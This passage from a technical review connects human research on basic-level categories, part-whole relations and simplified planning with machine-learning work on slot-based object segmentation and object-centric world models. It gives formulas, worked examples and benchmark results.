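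The basic level varies with the person and the kind of object. Rosch and colleagues expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic, but the students they tested treated "tree" and "fish" that way. The team wondered whether a fish specialist would have done the same. If experience can shift the basic level, the most useful level of detail for an artificial agent may also depend on what it has seen. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) found that two openly available models that process images and text, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, also prefer basic-level names and reproduce the shift that expertise causes in people. The researchers attribute this to the human data in the models' training. The study concerns naming, so it gives little evidence about whether such a model uses the categories to predict what an object will do.

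### Why parts cluster at the basic level

Tversky and Hemenway went back to the attribute lists for the six taxonomies and separated parts from everything else, using a dictionary definition, the "has a" test and the majority opinion of untrained judges. A saw's handle, teeth, blade and edge counted as parts, but "cuts" and "sharp" did not. Parts made up 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level. Before the judges corrected the lists, the shares were 38%, 66% and 58%. People know that a desk lamp has the same parts as any other lamp, but they tend not to mention it.

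Parts also separate basic categories from each other. Tversky and Hemenway took 20 kinds of vehicle and counted how many had each attribute. The median part belonged to three of them and the median other attribute to six, so the vehicles differed mainly in their parts. The pattern reversed within a basic category. Across ten kinds of table, from card tables to picnic tables, the median part belonged to nine and the median other attribute to two, so the tables shared most of their parts and differed in other ways.

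Tversky and Hemenway's explanation is that people act on the parts of objects. They sit on the seat of a chair and lean against its back, and they peel a banana and eat the pulp. People therefore use the same movements on objects with the same parts. The arrangement of parts also largely determines an object's shape, which would explain why shape and movement single out the same level of the taxonomy.

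Tversky and Hemenway concluded that shape alone could not explain why people prefer one level of a taxonomy. An object's outline changes with the viewpoint and when its parts move, and some important parts, such as a television's screen, hardly affect the outline. Their evidence is correlational, though. They showed that parts accumulate at the level people prefer, but not that the parts cause the preference.

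### A basic level without shared parts

Gregory Murphy suspected that parts were incidental to people's preference for the basic level of a taxonomy. People might prefer any level whose categories are both informative, because members share many attributes, and distinctive, because neighbouring categories share few. Real objects might meet both conditions through their parts. He could not find a real taxonomy in which parts were not concentrated at the basic level, so he made an artificial one.

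*Parts in object concepts* (Murphy, 1991) used 16 rectangles cut from coloured paper in its first experiments. Colour divided them into two broad categories, one blue or yellow and the other red or green. Edges and internal patterns divided each of these into two middle categories, and a detail such as the size of the circles divided each middle category again. Students listed attributes, judges looked for parts, and other students rated the similarity of pairs of rectangles from 1 to 9. Finally, 18 students learned nonsense names for all the categories and pressed a button to indicate whether a rectangle matched a name.

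| Level | Attributes | Parts | Similarity gap | Time to confirm a correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 779 ms |
| Middle | 6.75 | 1.25 | 4.3 | 688 ms |
| Low | 7.62 | 1.875 | 1.4 | 776 ms |

The similarity gap is how much more alike two members of one category seemed than two members of neighbouring categories. On attributes, similarity and speed, the middle level resembled a basic category such as "chair", although its categories had barely more than one part each. Murphy compared this with about six for natural basic categories.

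Murphy then used drawings of invented tools that did have distinctive parts. Adding colours and textures that marked the middle categories increased their speed advantage over the lowest categories. Adding such features to the broadest categories removed the middle categories' advantage over them. He concluded that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level.

Tversky and Hemenway (1991), in *Parts and the basic level in natural categories and artificial stimuli*, objected that Murphy's rectangles looked like postage stamps, had no functions and were all the same shape. Members of a natural broad category, such as vehicles, usually share a function, but members of Murphy's shared only colours, so even his broadest categories were more like varieties of chair than like furniture. They thought the results with tools showed only that adding colours made some drawings easier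 to tell apart and others harder. They also doubted that asking for necessary and sufficient conditions would be useful, since psychologists had largely given up looking for them in natural categories.

In his reply, *More on parts in object concepts*, Murphy (1991) conceded that the rectangles were unnatural and said that a replication with more natural objects would be worthwhile. But he thought the complaint about missing functions and shapes assumed that these matter, which is what he had removed them to test. He also argued that if the rectangles were too strange to reveal anything about categories, it would be a surprising coincidence that three different measures all gave the usual pattern. He thought the objection that some drawings were easier to tell apart just restated his own explanation.

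Murphy has the stronger argument about classification. Unlike the earlier work, his experiments varied the parts, and people readily used correlated features that were not parts. However, his participants only described, compared and classified the rectangles. Tversky and Hemenway pointed out that he had not disputed their claim that parts let people infer function from appearance, and an agent that manipulates objects needs to make this inference.

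### What "part of" can mean

A designer can safely let an agent chain inferences through a hierarchy of kinds. Hamburg is a city and cities are human settlements, so Hamburg is a human settlement. The same reasoning often holds for parts. The carburettor is part of the engine and the engine is part of the car, so the carburettor is part of the car. But Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann's *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* gives an example where it fails. Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but the arm is not part of the department.

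The failure occurs because "part of" changes its meaning halfway through. An arm is a component of a body, while a philosopher is a member of a department. Winston and colleagues distinguish six relations that English speakers express with the word "part":

- component and object, as with a pedal and a bicycle
- member and collection, as with a ship and a fleet
- portion and mass, as with a slice and a pie
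- material and object, as with steel and a car
- stage and activity, as with paying and shopping
- place and area, as with the Everglades and Florida

Winston and colleagues distinguish kinds of "part of" relation by asking whether the part must be in a particular position to do its job, whether it is the same sort of thing as the whole, and whether it can be removed. A cup's handle has to be in the right place to work, is not itself a cup, and can come off, whereas a slice of pie is still pie. They argue that inference along "part of" is reliable as long as the kind of relation stays the same. An agent's hierarchy of components should therefore not also contain sets of mugs or rooms full of furniture.

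Even when every link in a chain seems to be a component, skipping a link can sound wrong. A door has a handle and a house has a door, but it sounds odd to say that the house has a handle. The linguist D. A. Cruse suggested that this is because the handle moves the door and not the house. Winston and colleagues countered that a valve in a carburettor does not act on the whole car either, yet people accept that the car has the valve. They preferred Cruse's other explanation, that people hear "the house has a door" as a statement about attachment, which does not carry over from one link to the next. Whichever explanation is right, a world model has to represent the difference Cruse noticed. It should predict that when a robot pulls the handle, the door will swing and the house will stay put, and a list of what is part of what does not contain that information.

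Cruse also distinguished parts from pieces. Cutting up a typewriter with a hacksaw produces pieces, which have arbitrary boundaries and no particular function. Cutting an image into equal squares produces pieces in much the same sense, which is a reason to be careful about calling every fragment of an object a part.

### Planning with a few objects

Categories and parts describe what people know about objects in general, but people use only some of this knowledge for any particular plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021; published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues proposed a rule for what people include in a simplified version of a task, which they call a construal. In their example, someone dragging a coffee table across a living room may think about how the table moves but leave out the couch, and then back into the couch.

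A construal c is a subset of the cause-and-effect relations in the environment. The person makes the best plan π_c for the simplified world and then carries it out in the real one. The value of the construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is how well the plan works in reality and |c| is the number of effects the person keeps in mind. This differs from the abstractions that merge states. A construal leaves all the states in place and simplifies the transition model, by dropping effects such as "the couch blocks the way".

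Ho and colleagues tested the rule with mazes on a screen. Participants moved a blue dot to a goal past seven obstacles, whose arrangement changed from maze to maze. In the model, each step and each obstacle in the construal subtracts one point. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps but an obstacle blocks it, and the way round takes 14. A person who ignores the obstacle plans the direct route and gets stuck, losing a point at every step. Including the obstacle gives a value of −14 − 1 = −15, leaving aside the model's slight discounting of later steps. Also including an obstacle in a far corner lowers the value to −16 without improving the route. The model computes the value of all 2⁷ = 128 subsets of the obstacles. It assumes that people tend to choose higher-value subsets, and from this it derives the probability that a person has each obstacle in mind.

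In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model's probabilities predicted their ratings. Self-reports of awareness are subjective, so Ho and colleagues also built mazes with obstacles that lay far from the best path but mattered for finding it. Afterwards they showed participants two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The model predicted how often people were right and how confident they were.

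Ho and colleagues used two control groups to test whether people simply remember what they look at or pass. One group looked at the same patterns for the same time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route, and so moved through the maze without planning. After the researchers accounted for both groups' answers, the model still explained part of the planners' memory. In another version, obstacles were hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and participants tended to uncover those that the model rated as useful. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, including distance from the path. On all nine measures, removing the model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy.

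The results support the model as a description of what people represent, but it can't describe how they choose what to represent. Trying all 128 subsets of obstacles to find the best one takes more work than planning once with every obstacle. Ho and colleagues present the calculation as a standard for comparison and leave the mental process to later research.

### Replies and follow-ups to 2026

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose such a process. Their simulated planner begins with almost no obstacles in memory. It imagines moving towards the goal, checks the scene just ahead of the imagined position, and adds an obstacle to memory only when it is about to hit it. It gradually forgets obstacles that have not mattered for a while. The planner therefore never has to compare construals.

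The two accounts make different predictions when two routes look equally good but an obstacle blocks one of them further on. Under Ho and colleagues' rule, people should always represent that obstacle. Chen and colleagues' planner represents it only if it tries the blocked route. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from the original experiments and found that their model fitted the memory results slightly better than Ho and colleagues' rule, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.93. The difference was much larger for the obstacles people chose to uncover with the mouse, at 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in another. The planner also represented fewer objects on average in 40 randomly generated mazes. Chen and colleagues also report support for it in a second task, in which people predict where a ball will land after falling through obstacles.

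This design is attractive for an artificial agent because the agent doesn't have to judge in advance what is relevant. But it relies on objects in the tasks affecting one another only when they are close together, and on the whole scene staying in view so that the planner can look again at anything it has left out. A robot that needs to remember what is in a closed cupboard could not use this design.

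People also represent things they don't need. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its two nearest neighbours, even after controlling for how useful the obstacle was. The effect varied a lot from person to person. Awareness matched the usefulness rule more closely when the relevant obstacles lay mostly on one side of the maze. These findings suggest that visual attention selects regions as well as objects, so people also represent irrelevant things that sit beside important ones. There is no reason to build this effect into an artificial agent that stores objects separately.

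People can keep using a simplification after it stops being useful. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) reports two online studies of why people who plan flexibly also get stuck on one way of seeing a problem. One example is functional fixedness, the tendency to overlook unusual uses for a familiar object. Someone who treats a mug only as a drinking vessel may fail to see that it could also hold down a stack of papers. The proposed explanation is that switching to a different representation takes effort, in addition to the effort of keeping details in mind. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) inverts the model of construals to infer from people's behaviour what they tend to ignore, such as ice.

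Ho and colleagues, citing Tversky and Hemenway (1984), suggest that choosing construals may be closely connected with learning structured representations such as objects and their parts. Their mazes did not test this, because each obstacle was a solid blue block that was either in the way or not, and participants never had to work out where one object ended and the next began.

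## Separating an image into objects and parts

Unlike the people in Ho and colleagues' mazes, a robot has to find the objects before it can describe each one separately or sort them by part and kind. Its camera supplies only a grid of pixels, which doesn't mark where a mug ends and the table begins. Researchers usually train a neural network to divide up the image by compressing it into a small set of vectors, called slots, in the hope that each slot will represent one object.

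### Slot Attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the algorithm that most later work builds on. A neural network first turns the image into feature vectors xᵢ, typically one for each small square patch. The algorithm draws K slots sⱼ from a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and spread. It then runs a sequence of four steps, usually three times.

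1. Compare every patch i with every slot j. The score is Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps that produce vectors of the same length, D.
2. Turn the scores into shares with a softmax over the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(Mᵢₗ), summed over all slots l.
3. Average the patches for each slot, weighted by the slot's shares: uⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σ aᵢⱼ, with both sums over all patches i. Here v is another learned linear map.
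4. Update each slot: sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ), then sⱼ ← sⱼ + MLP(sⱼ). The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network that blends the old vector with the new average in learned proportions. The MLP is a small feedforward network that refines the result.

The softmax in step 2 is the main reason different slots come to represent different objects. The shares of each patch add up to 1 across the slots, so a slot can take more of a patch only if the other slots get less. Locatello and colleagues describe this as competition between slots. Ordinary attention normalizes over the patches instead, so every slot could attend to the same mug and none to the table.

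Suppose three patches show a mug's body, its handle and a teapot. Slot A's shares of these patches are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and slot B's are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Slot A's shares add up to 1.8, so its weighted average of the patches is 50% body, 44% handle and 6% teapot. Slot B's average is 75% teapot. After the update, slot A is more like the mug patches, so its share of them tends to rise in the next round. The process resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

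All slots use the same learned maps, so any slot can hold any object, and the number of slots can change after training. The order of the slots has no meaning, which suits scenes with interchangeable cups, but a mug may be in slot 3 in one image and slot 5 in the next. The division in step 3 is another weakness, because a slot with almost no attention weight still receives a full-strength update. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) scales such updates down, which gave cleaner masks on synthetic videos.

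The four steps do not define objects, so objects have to emerge from training. During training, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then adds up the pictures, weighted by the masks, to reconstruct the original image. The slots are too few and too short to store everything. When a scene consists of simple shapes, storing one shape per slot is an efficient way to use them.

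### Two scores for masks

To check whether slots match objects, researchers mostly use two scores that compare each slot's mask with a correct one, drawn by a person or supplied by the program that rendered the scene.

The foreground adjusted Rand index, or FG-ARI, measures whether two groupings agree about pairs of pixels. *xMOD* (2025) describes it as counting the pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. It leaves out all pixels that belong to the background in the correct masks. Let A be the number of pairs that the correct masks put together, B the number that the predicted masks put together, and P the number that both do. If T is the number of all pairs, chance alone would give P a value of about E = AB / T. The score is

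FG-ARI = (P − E) / ((A + B) / 2 − E),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random grouping.

Mean best overlap (mBO) measures how closely the predicted masks fit the correct ones. For each correct mask, it finds the predicted mask with the highest intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. It then averages these IoU values. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) notes that a single predicted mask can count for several objects.

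Suppose a mug and a teapot cover six patches each. A model gives the teapot one slot but splits the mug between two, one with four patches of body and the other with two patches of handle. Then A = 15 + 15 = 30, B = 15 + 6 + 1 = 22, P = 22, T = 66 and E = 10, so FG-ARI is 12 / 16 = 0.75. The best overlap is 1 for the teapot and 4/6 for the mug, so mBO is 0.83. Separating the handle lowers both scores, although it would help an agent pick up the mug.

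Each score can also reward a bad result. *Dual-State Slot Attention* simulates a slot that covers an entire image containing a single object. FG-ARI is a perfect 1.0 because all the object's pixels are together, while mBO is 0.147. In another simulation, the background is split into fragments, but FG-ARI is still 0.958 and mBO 0.770 because neither score checks the background. *SPOT* (2023) recommends relying more on mBO. *xMOD* adds that counting pixels favours large objects, so when a model misses small things, such as handles, its score drops only slightly.

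### From coloured shapes to photographs

Slot Attention worked very well on simple synthetic scenes. Locatello and colleagues report an FG-ARI of 98.8% on rendered images of up to six geometric solids and 91.3% on flat coloured shapes. When they replaced the algorithm with an ordinary feedforward network, the scores fell to about 60%. But on photographs, the slots divided the image into regions that corresponded poorly to objects.

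In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) suspected that pixels were the wrong reconstruction target. A model can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting the colours roughly right, which reveals the objects only if each has its own colour. Their model, DINOSAUR, instead reconstructs features from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images. These feature vectors are fairly uniform within an object. The loss is ‖y − h‖², where h contains the image's DINO features and y is the decoder's reconstruction of them from the slots.

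Further tests support this diagnosis. With pixels as the target, even a pretrained encoder produced striped masks. With features as the target, an encoder trained from scratch did about as well as a pretrained one. Features from four pretraining methods all worked, with FG-ARI between 37.7% and 40.9% on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. In terms of state abstraction, DINOSAUR's slots only have to keep what the pretrained network kept, so they can discard much of the pixel detail.

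Scores of around 40% are still far below those on synthetic scenes, and the groupings depend on design choices unrelated to objects. DINOSAUR's simpler decoder processes each slot independently and tends to separate individual objects, while a more powerful decoder reconstructs the whole image jointly and tends to put several objects of the same kind into one slot. With the more powerful decoder, DINOSAUR scores 39.7% mBO on COCO when the correct masks cover whole classes, but 31.6% when they cover individual objects.

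The number of slots has a similar effect. With too few, DINOSAUR merges related objects, which can mean grouping them by kind, and with too many it splits objects into parts. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, FG-ARI fell from 79.3% with 11 slots to 65.1% with 24, although 24 is enough for every object and the background. Seitzer and colleagues chose one number for each dataset, which suits only the average scene. Newer methods such as *QASA* (2026) adapt the number to the image.

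### Capsules and GLOM

Before slots became popular, researchers had tried to build part–whole structure into neural networks, as in the capsule networks that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton presented in 2017. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents one type of part or object, together with properties such as its position and orientation. Each part capsule predicts the properties of the wholes it could belong to, and a routing procedure repeatedly strengthens its link to the whole for which its predictions match those of other parts. For example, a handle and a cylinder in the right relative positions would make matching predictions for a mug.

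Slot Attention's loop resembles this routing, but Locatello and colleagues deliberately did not specialize slots by object type. They argue that tying a capsule to a particular type of object could harm generalization, whereas a slot can hold anything. The drawback is that slots have no built-in knowledge of how parts fit together.

Hinton's GLOM gives each location in an image a column of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. At a location on a mug's handle, one vector would describe the handle and the next the mug. Neighbouring locations on the same mug should converge on identical mug vectors, while their part vectors differ between handle and body. These "islands" of identical vectors form a tree of parts and wholes. GLOM was only a proposal, but other researchers have since built models on its principles, including Agglomerator and HiLite. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues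 conclude in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026) that finding robust, meaningful hierarchies in complex photographs remains difficult.

### Two levels of slots

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues test the most direct way to get a part hierarchy from slots, which is to run Slot Attention twice. Both models start from the features that DINOv2, a successor to DINO, computes for 256 patches of an image.

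- The top-down model first finds seven object slots. It then applies each object's mask to the patch features and runs a shared second module on what remains, which yields four part slots per object and 28 in all.
- The bottom-up model first finds 32 part slots. Its second module takes these slots as input instead of the patches, and groups them into seven object slots.

At both levels, slots exchange information with one another, an idea Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues take from GLOM. Each level has its own decoder that reconstructs the original patch features, and training minimizes the sum of the two reconstruction errors.

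The team then froze these models and trained a language model to use their slots to caption COCO photographs and answer questions about images from GQA. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions. The comparison includes an ordinary seven-slot DINOSAUR, a 35-slot DINOSAUR that matches the top-down model's total number of slots, and a control that passes all the patch features to the language model without grouping them.

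| Input to the language model | Vectors | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrouped patches | 256 | 104.06 | 49.28% |
| One level, 7 slots | 7 | 99.34 | 47.45% |
| One level, 35 slots | 35 | 99.21 | 48.09% |
| Top-down, parts only | 28 | 100.16 | 48.63% |
| Top-down, both levels | 35 | 99.85 | 48.41% |
| Bottom-up, both levels | 39 | 97.19 | 47.46% |

The top-down model with both levels answers about one percentage point more questions correctly than the seven-slot model. A 35-slot control without a hierarchy achieves two thirds of that gain, and the rest is no larger than the variation between training runs. The part slots alone do slightly better than both levels together. With features from two other networks, the top-down model again beat the 35-slot control on questions, by 0.5 and 0.7 points, but those comparisons used a single run each. Any benefit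 from the hierarchy is small.

Ungrouped patches scored highest on both tasks, with all three feature networks. The comparison is unequal, because the patches use about 98,000 numbers per image and the 35 top-down slots use about 5,400. The slots score only a few per cent lower with an eighteenth as many numbers, which might be a worthwhile trade-off for an agent that has to predict many steps ahead. Captioning and question answering can't test this, because they involve no actions.

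Mask quality didn't predict usefulness. The bottom-up model had the highest FG-ARI on COCO, 41.3%, but the lowest captioning score. The 35-slot control had about half the FG-ARI of the seven-slot model but answered more questions correctly.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also compared the learned parts with PACO, a dataset in which people have outlined and labelled the parts of common objects. They counted a part as found if a predicted mask overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. The top-down model found 2.21% of the annotated parts, and the bottom-up model found 1.74%. The team could check whether a part was linked to the right object only if the predicted parent also matched an annotated object. For the top-down model, this left 0.73% of the annotated parts, and it linked 96% of these correctly. This accuracy is largely a result of the design, because the top-down model only looks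 for parts inside an object it has already marked out.

The test is harsh because each patch covers a square 14 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so a mug's handle may be smaller than a single patch. The models also struggled with whole objects, finding only about 5% of those annotated. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues lowered the threshold to an IoU of 0.25, the top-down model found 10.4% of the parts.

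### Why reconstruction does not single out parts

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. A scene can be validly divided in many ways, and a reconstruction loss does not favor the one the designer wants. In their example, a model can represent a chair as one object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many smaller surfaces and edges, and can reconstruct the image from any of these. A second level of slots adds another grouping, but the objective still does not favor the one that people or agents would find useful.

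The reconstruction loss favours groupings that reduce error, whether or not they match objects or parts. With a fixed number of slots, a model reduces its error most by giving separate slots to large regions whose features differ. A patterned tablecloth may therefore get two slots while a mug shares one with its saucer. The mug's handle covers few patches and may have much the same features as the body, so separating it improves the reconstruction very little. Reconstruction therefore tends to produce what Cruse calls pieces rather than parts.

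Better architectures alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues recommend adding a signal from outside the image, such as motion, interaction, language or weak supervision. The signal has to make the division depend on something an agent cares about, but it doesn't have to identify one correct division, since the useful one depends on the task.

### Labels and names

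The most direct training signal is a set of masks drawn by people. *HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains three Slot Attention modules side by side on the same DINOv2 features. One separates foreground from background, another groups objects by category, and the third finds individual objects. The method uses category masks for only 10% of the training images, and adds a loss that encourages each slot at a finer level to resemble one at the coarser level.

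On COCO, HSA reached an adjusted Rand index of 55.2% for categories and 47.1% for individual objects. The best single-level models with the same 10% of labels reached 43.1% and 37.1%. For individual objects, the labels hardly helped the single-level models, whose best score without them was 36.7%. This suggests that the labels helped mainly when combined with the three-level design.

HSA's hierarchy is closer to a taxonomy than a partonomy, and none of its levels contains parts. Madan and colleagues argue that such a hierarchy cannot emerge without supervision, because category names are human constructs and not visual patterns. That is too strong for categories such as "car", since DINOSAUR's more powerful decoder groups objects of the same kind without labels. The argument is more convincing for broad categories such as "vehicle" or "furniture", because Rosch and colleagues found that their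 members share few attributes and have little similarity in shape.

Part masks such as those in PACO could provide similar supervision for a partonomy. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used these masks only for testing, so their results don't show how much a two-level model would gain from training on them. Masks still leave the level of detail ambiguous if annotators have not agreed on one. SAM2, a widely used segmentation model, learned from a vast number of masks, but *GLASS* (2024) reports that its automatic output divides images too finely or too coarsely depending on the settings.

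Language lets a user choose the level of detail for each image. *CTRL-O* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025) adds the vector for a phrase to one of the initial slots, so that the slot should settle on whatever the phrase describes. Someone could then ask for a car's wheel instead of the whole car. With this change alone, the right slot landed on the right object in only 8.1% of cases, because the model could reconstruct the image just as well without using the phrase. Adding a contrastive loss, which rewards the model when the image features that a slot attends to match its own phrase better than other phrases, raised this figure to 56.3%. Giving the phrase to the decoder as well raised it to 61.3%. A version trained on the correct masks reached 71.2%.

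These figures overstate what words alone can do, because Didolkar and colleagues gave the model the position of each object's centre as well as its name. They did this because COCO images often contain several objects of one kind. The names also referred to whole objects, so the experiment did not measure how well the method finds parts. Language is still appealing for an agent that meets new kinds of object, because a robot that has never seen a watering can may not be able to use its name but can still look for "the handle".

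### Motion and interaction

An agent that moves things can also learn which parts of a scene form one object by seeing what moves together. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke showed that infants in their first months use motion to divide the world into units. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test that a program can apply to a single photograph, in which two points belong to the same object if they tend to move together when something pushes one of them.

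SpelkeNet is a model trained on about 7,000 hours of internet video, along with other recordings, to predict optical flow, the displacement of each point in an image from one frame to the next. To find the object at a given point, the program specifies a small movement there, called a "virtual poke", while keeping the camera still, and SpelkeNet predicts how the rest of the image would move. The program makes three predictions for each of eight poke directions and averages how closely every other point follows the poke. The points whose average exceeds a threshold form the object's mask.

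Repeated predictions are necessary because a push can have several outcomes. Pushing a person's hand, for example, may move only the hand or the whole person. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) had already defined objects by how they move under imaginary pushes, but its model makes only one prediction for each push. Venkatesh and colleagues found that this model blurred the possible outcomes together and often merged neighbouring objects.

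Venkatesh and colleagues tested the models on 500 images with masks of movable objects. Given a point on each object, SpelkeNet's masks had an average IoU of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for SAM2, 0.50 for the best masks from DINO features and 0.48 for the earlier motion model. SAM2 often marked out printed logos and other regions that do not move independently. The benchmark's definition of an object favours SpelkeNet, but its masks also worked better for moving objects within photographs. In all four editing programs the researchers tried, the results matched real photographs of the moved objects more closely than with SAM's masks. When the models were not given a point, SpelkeNet's average IoU fell to 0.57, against 0.68 for SAM2, though SAM2 proposed many more segments that matched no movable object.

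Video also provides evidence that an object persists while its appearance changes. *Dual-State Slot Attention* uses two vectors for each slot, one for how the object looks in the current frame and one for its identity, which training encourages to stay stable from frame to frame. Without any labels, it reached an FG-ARI of 70.1% over whole clips of real YouTube videos, compared with 63.0% for the best earlier method. This score drops when a model moves an object from one slot to another. The improvement is for whole objects, though, and does not show how to divide them into parts.

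Motion can reveal parts that move relative to each other, such as a teapot and its lid, but a mug's handle always moves with its body, so poking the mug will never separate the two. Grasping could separate them, because a gripper that closes easily around the handle may be too small for the body. A robot could find the boundary by trying grasps all over the mug and comparing the results. SpelkeNet's pokes are imaginary movements specified without a hand or gripper, so they cannot provide this evidence.

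## World models that predict object by object

Slots divide a world model's state into separate objects, so the model can predict what happens to each one. Planning works much as it does when the state is a single vector. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal image into slots, ideally one for each object, such as a mug, a teapot or the gripper, and one for the background. The predictor takes all the current slots and a candidate action, and predicts every slot one step later. The distance between the final prediction and the goal is usually (1/K) Σ ‖ŝₖ − gₖ‖², where K is the number of slots, ŝₖ is slot k in the final prediction and gₖ is the same slot in the goal.

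Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, use a common search procedure called the cross-entropy method. The program draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. With five predictions per sequence and 30 rounds, a single plan takes 45,000 runs of the predictor, so the size of the state has a large effect on how fast a robot can plan.

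Because slots have no fixed order, this formula may compare the mug with something else. To address this, the planner can find the one-to-one matching of slots with the smallest total distance every time it evaluates a forecast. Another remedy is to use an encoder such as SlotContrast, which is trained to keep each object in the same slot throughout a video.

The predictor also has to work out which objects an action affects. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) join the action's vector to each slot and pass each pair through the same small network, so every slot gets its own version of the action. When they used a single action vector to predict all the slots, the model performed poorly. Their agent, COMET, plans without a goal picture by searching a tree of predicted futures and estimating the reward along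 each branch. Across eight simulated tasks, it had a higher average score early in training than the methods they compared it with.

### C-SWM

*Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) introduced C-SWM, which predates Slot Attention and set the pattern for world models that predict object by object. C-SWM is trained from images without labels. Its encoder is an image network with K output maps, each serving as the mask of one object. A second network, shared by all objects, turns each mask into a short vector zₖ.

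The predictor is a graph network, which treats objects as nodes and computes a message for each pair:

eᵢⱼ = f_edge(zᵢ, zⱼ) and Δzⱼ = f_node(zⱼ, aⱼ, Σ eᵢⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

Here aⱼ is the action applied to object j, or zero if there is none. The prediction for the next step is zⱼ + Δzⱼ. All objects share two small networks, f_edge and f_node, so what the model learns from pushing one block applies to the others. The message eᵢⱼ lets the model learn that a block cannot move into an occupied square.

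To train the model, Kipf and colleagues adapted a method for representing facts in a database, in which a relation shifts the vector of one entity to that of another. In C-SWM the action does the shifting. The loss for one recorded step is

L = H + max(0, 1 − H̃), with H = (1/K) Σ d(zₖ + Δzₖ, z′ₖ) and H̃ = (1/K) Σ d(z̃ₖ, z′ₖ).

The function d is the squared distance, z′ₖ is the true next vector of object k, and z̃ₖ is the vector of slot k in an unrelated observation drawn at random from the data. The first term is the prediction error. The second is zero when the average squared distance between unrelated states is at least 1. If the encoder gave every image the same vectors, H and H̃ would both be 0 and the loss would be 1. A perfect predictor whose unrelated states are far enough apart has a loss of 0, so minimizing the loss discourages this collapse.

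Kipf and colleagues tested C-SWM on coloured shapes that an agent could slide around a grid, with about 6.4 million possible arrangements. They encoded the true next image along with many others and counted how often the true image's encoding was closest to the one the model predicted.

| Version | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full C-SWM | 100% | 99.9% |
| No messages between objects | 99.9% | 89.7% |
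| One undivided vector | 54.5% | 24.1% |
| Pixel reconstruction in place of the contrastive loss | 49.9% | 1.4% |
| Conventional autoencoder world model | 98.7% | 6.5% |

Without messages between objects, the model makes mistakes only when one shape blocks another. This is rare in a single step, but the errors add up over ten steps. The version that does not divide the state into objects has to learn the effect of each move separately for many arrangements of the shapes.

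The advantage was less consistent outside the grid. In the Atari game Pong, C-SWM did best with a single slot, at 11.5% after ten steps compared with 5.3% for five slots. In Space Invaders, five slots did better than one. The encoder cannot tell apart identical objects in the same scene, and the model assumes that every action has exactly one outcome. Kipf and colleagues did not use C-SWM for planning.

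### New combinations as a symmetry

C-SWM's test scenes contained new arrangements of the blocks it had trained on. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) also changes which objects appear. Each scene contains K objects from a library of N. If the library holds a mug, a wine glass, a teapot and a spoon, and two appear at a time, there are six possible combinations. An agent that has trained on the mug with the wine glass, and on the teapot with the spoon, has seen every object and should be able to handle the mug with the teapot. With 20 objects and five per scene, there are 15,504 combinations, too many to train on them all.

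Zhao and colleagues expressed this requirement as a symmetry. Let σ be any rule that replaces each object in the library with another, one to one. A model generalises perfectly to new combinations if

T(σs′ | σs, σa) = T(s′ | s, a)

for every σ, where T is the learned transition model. In other words, replacing the objects in the scene replaces them in the prediction and changes nothing else. The average difference between the two sides measures how far a model falls short.

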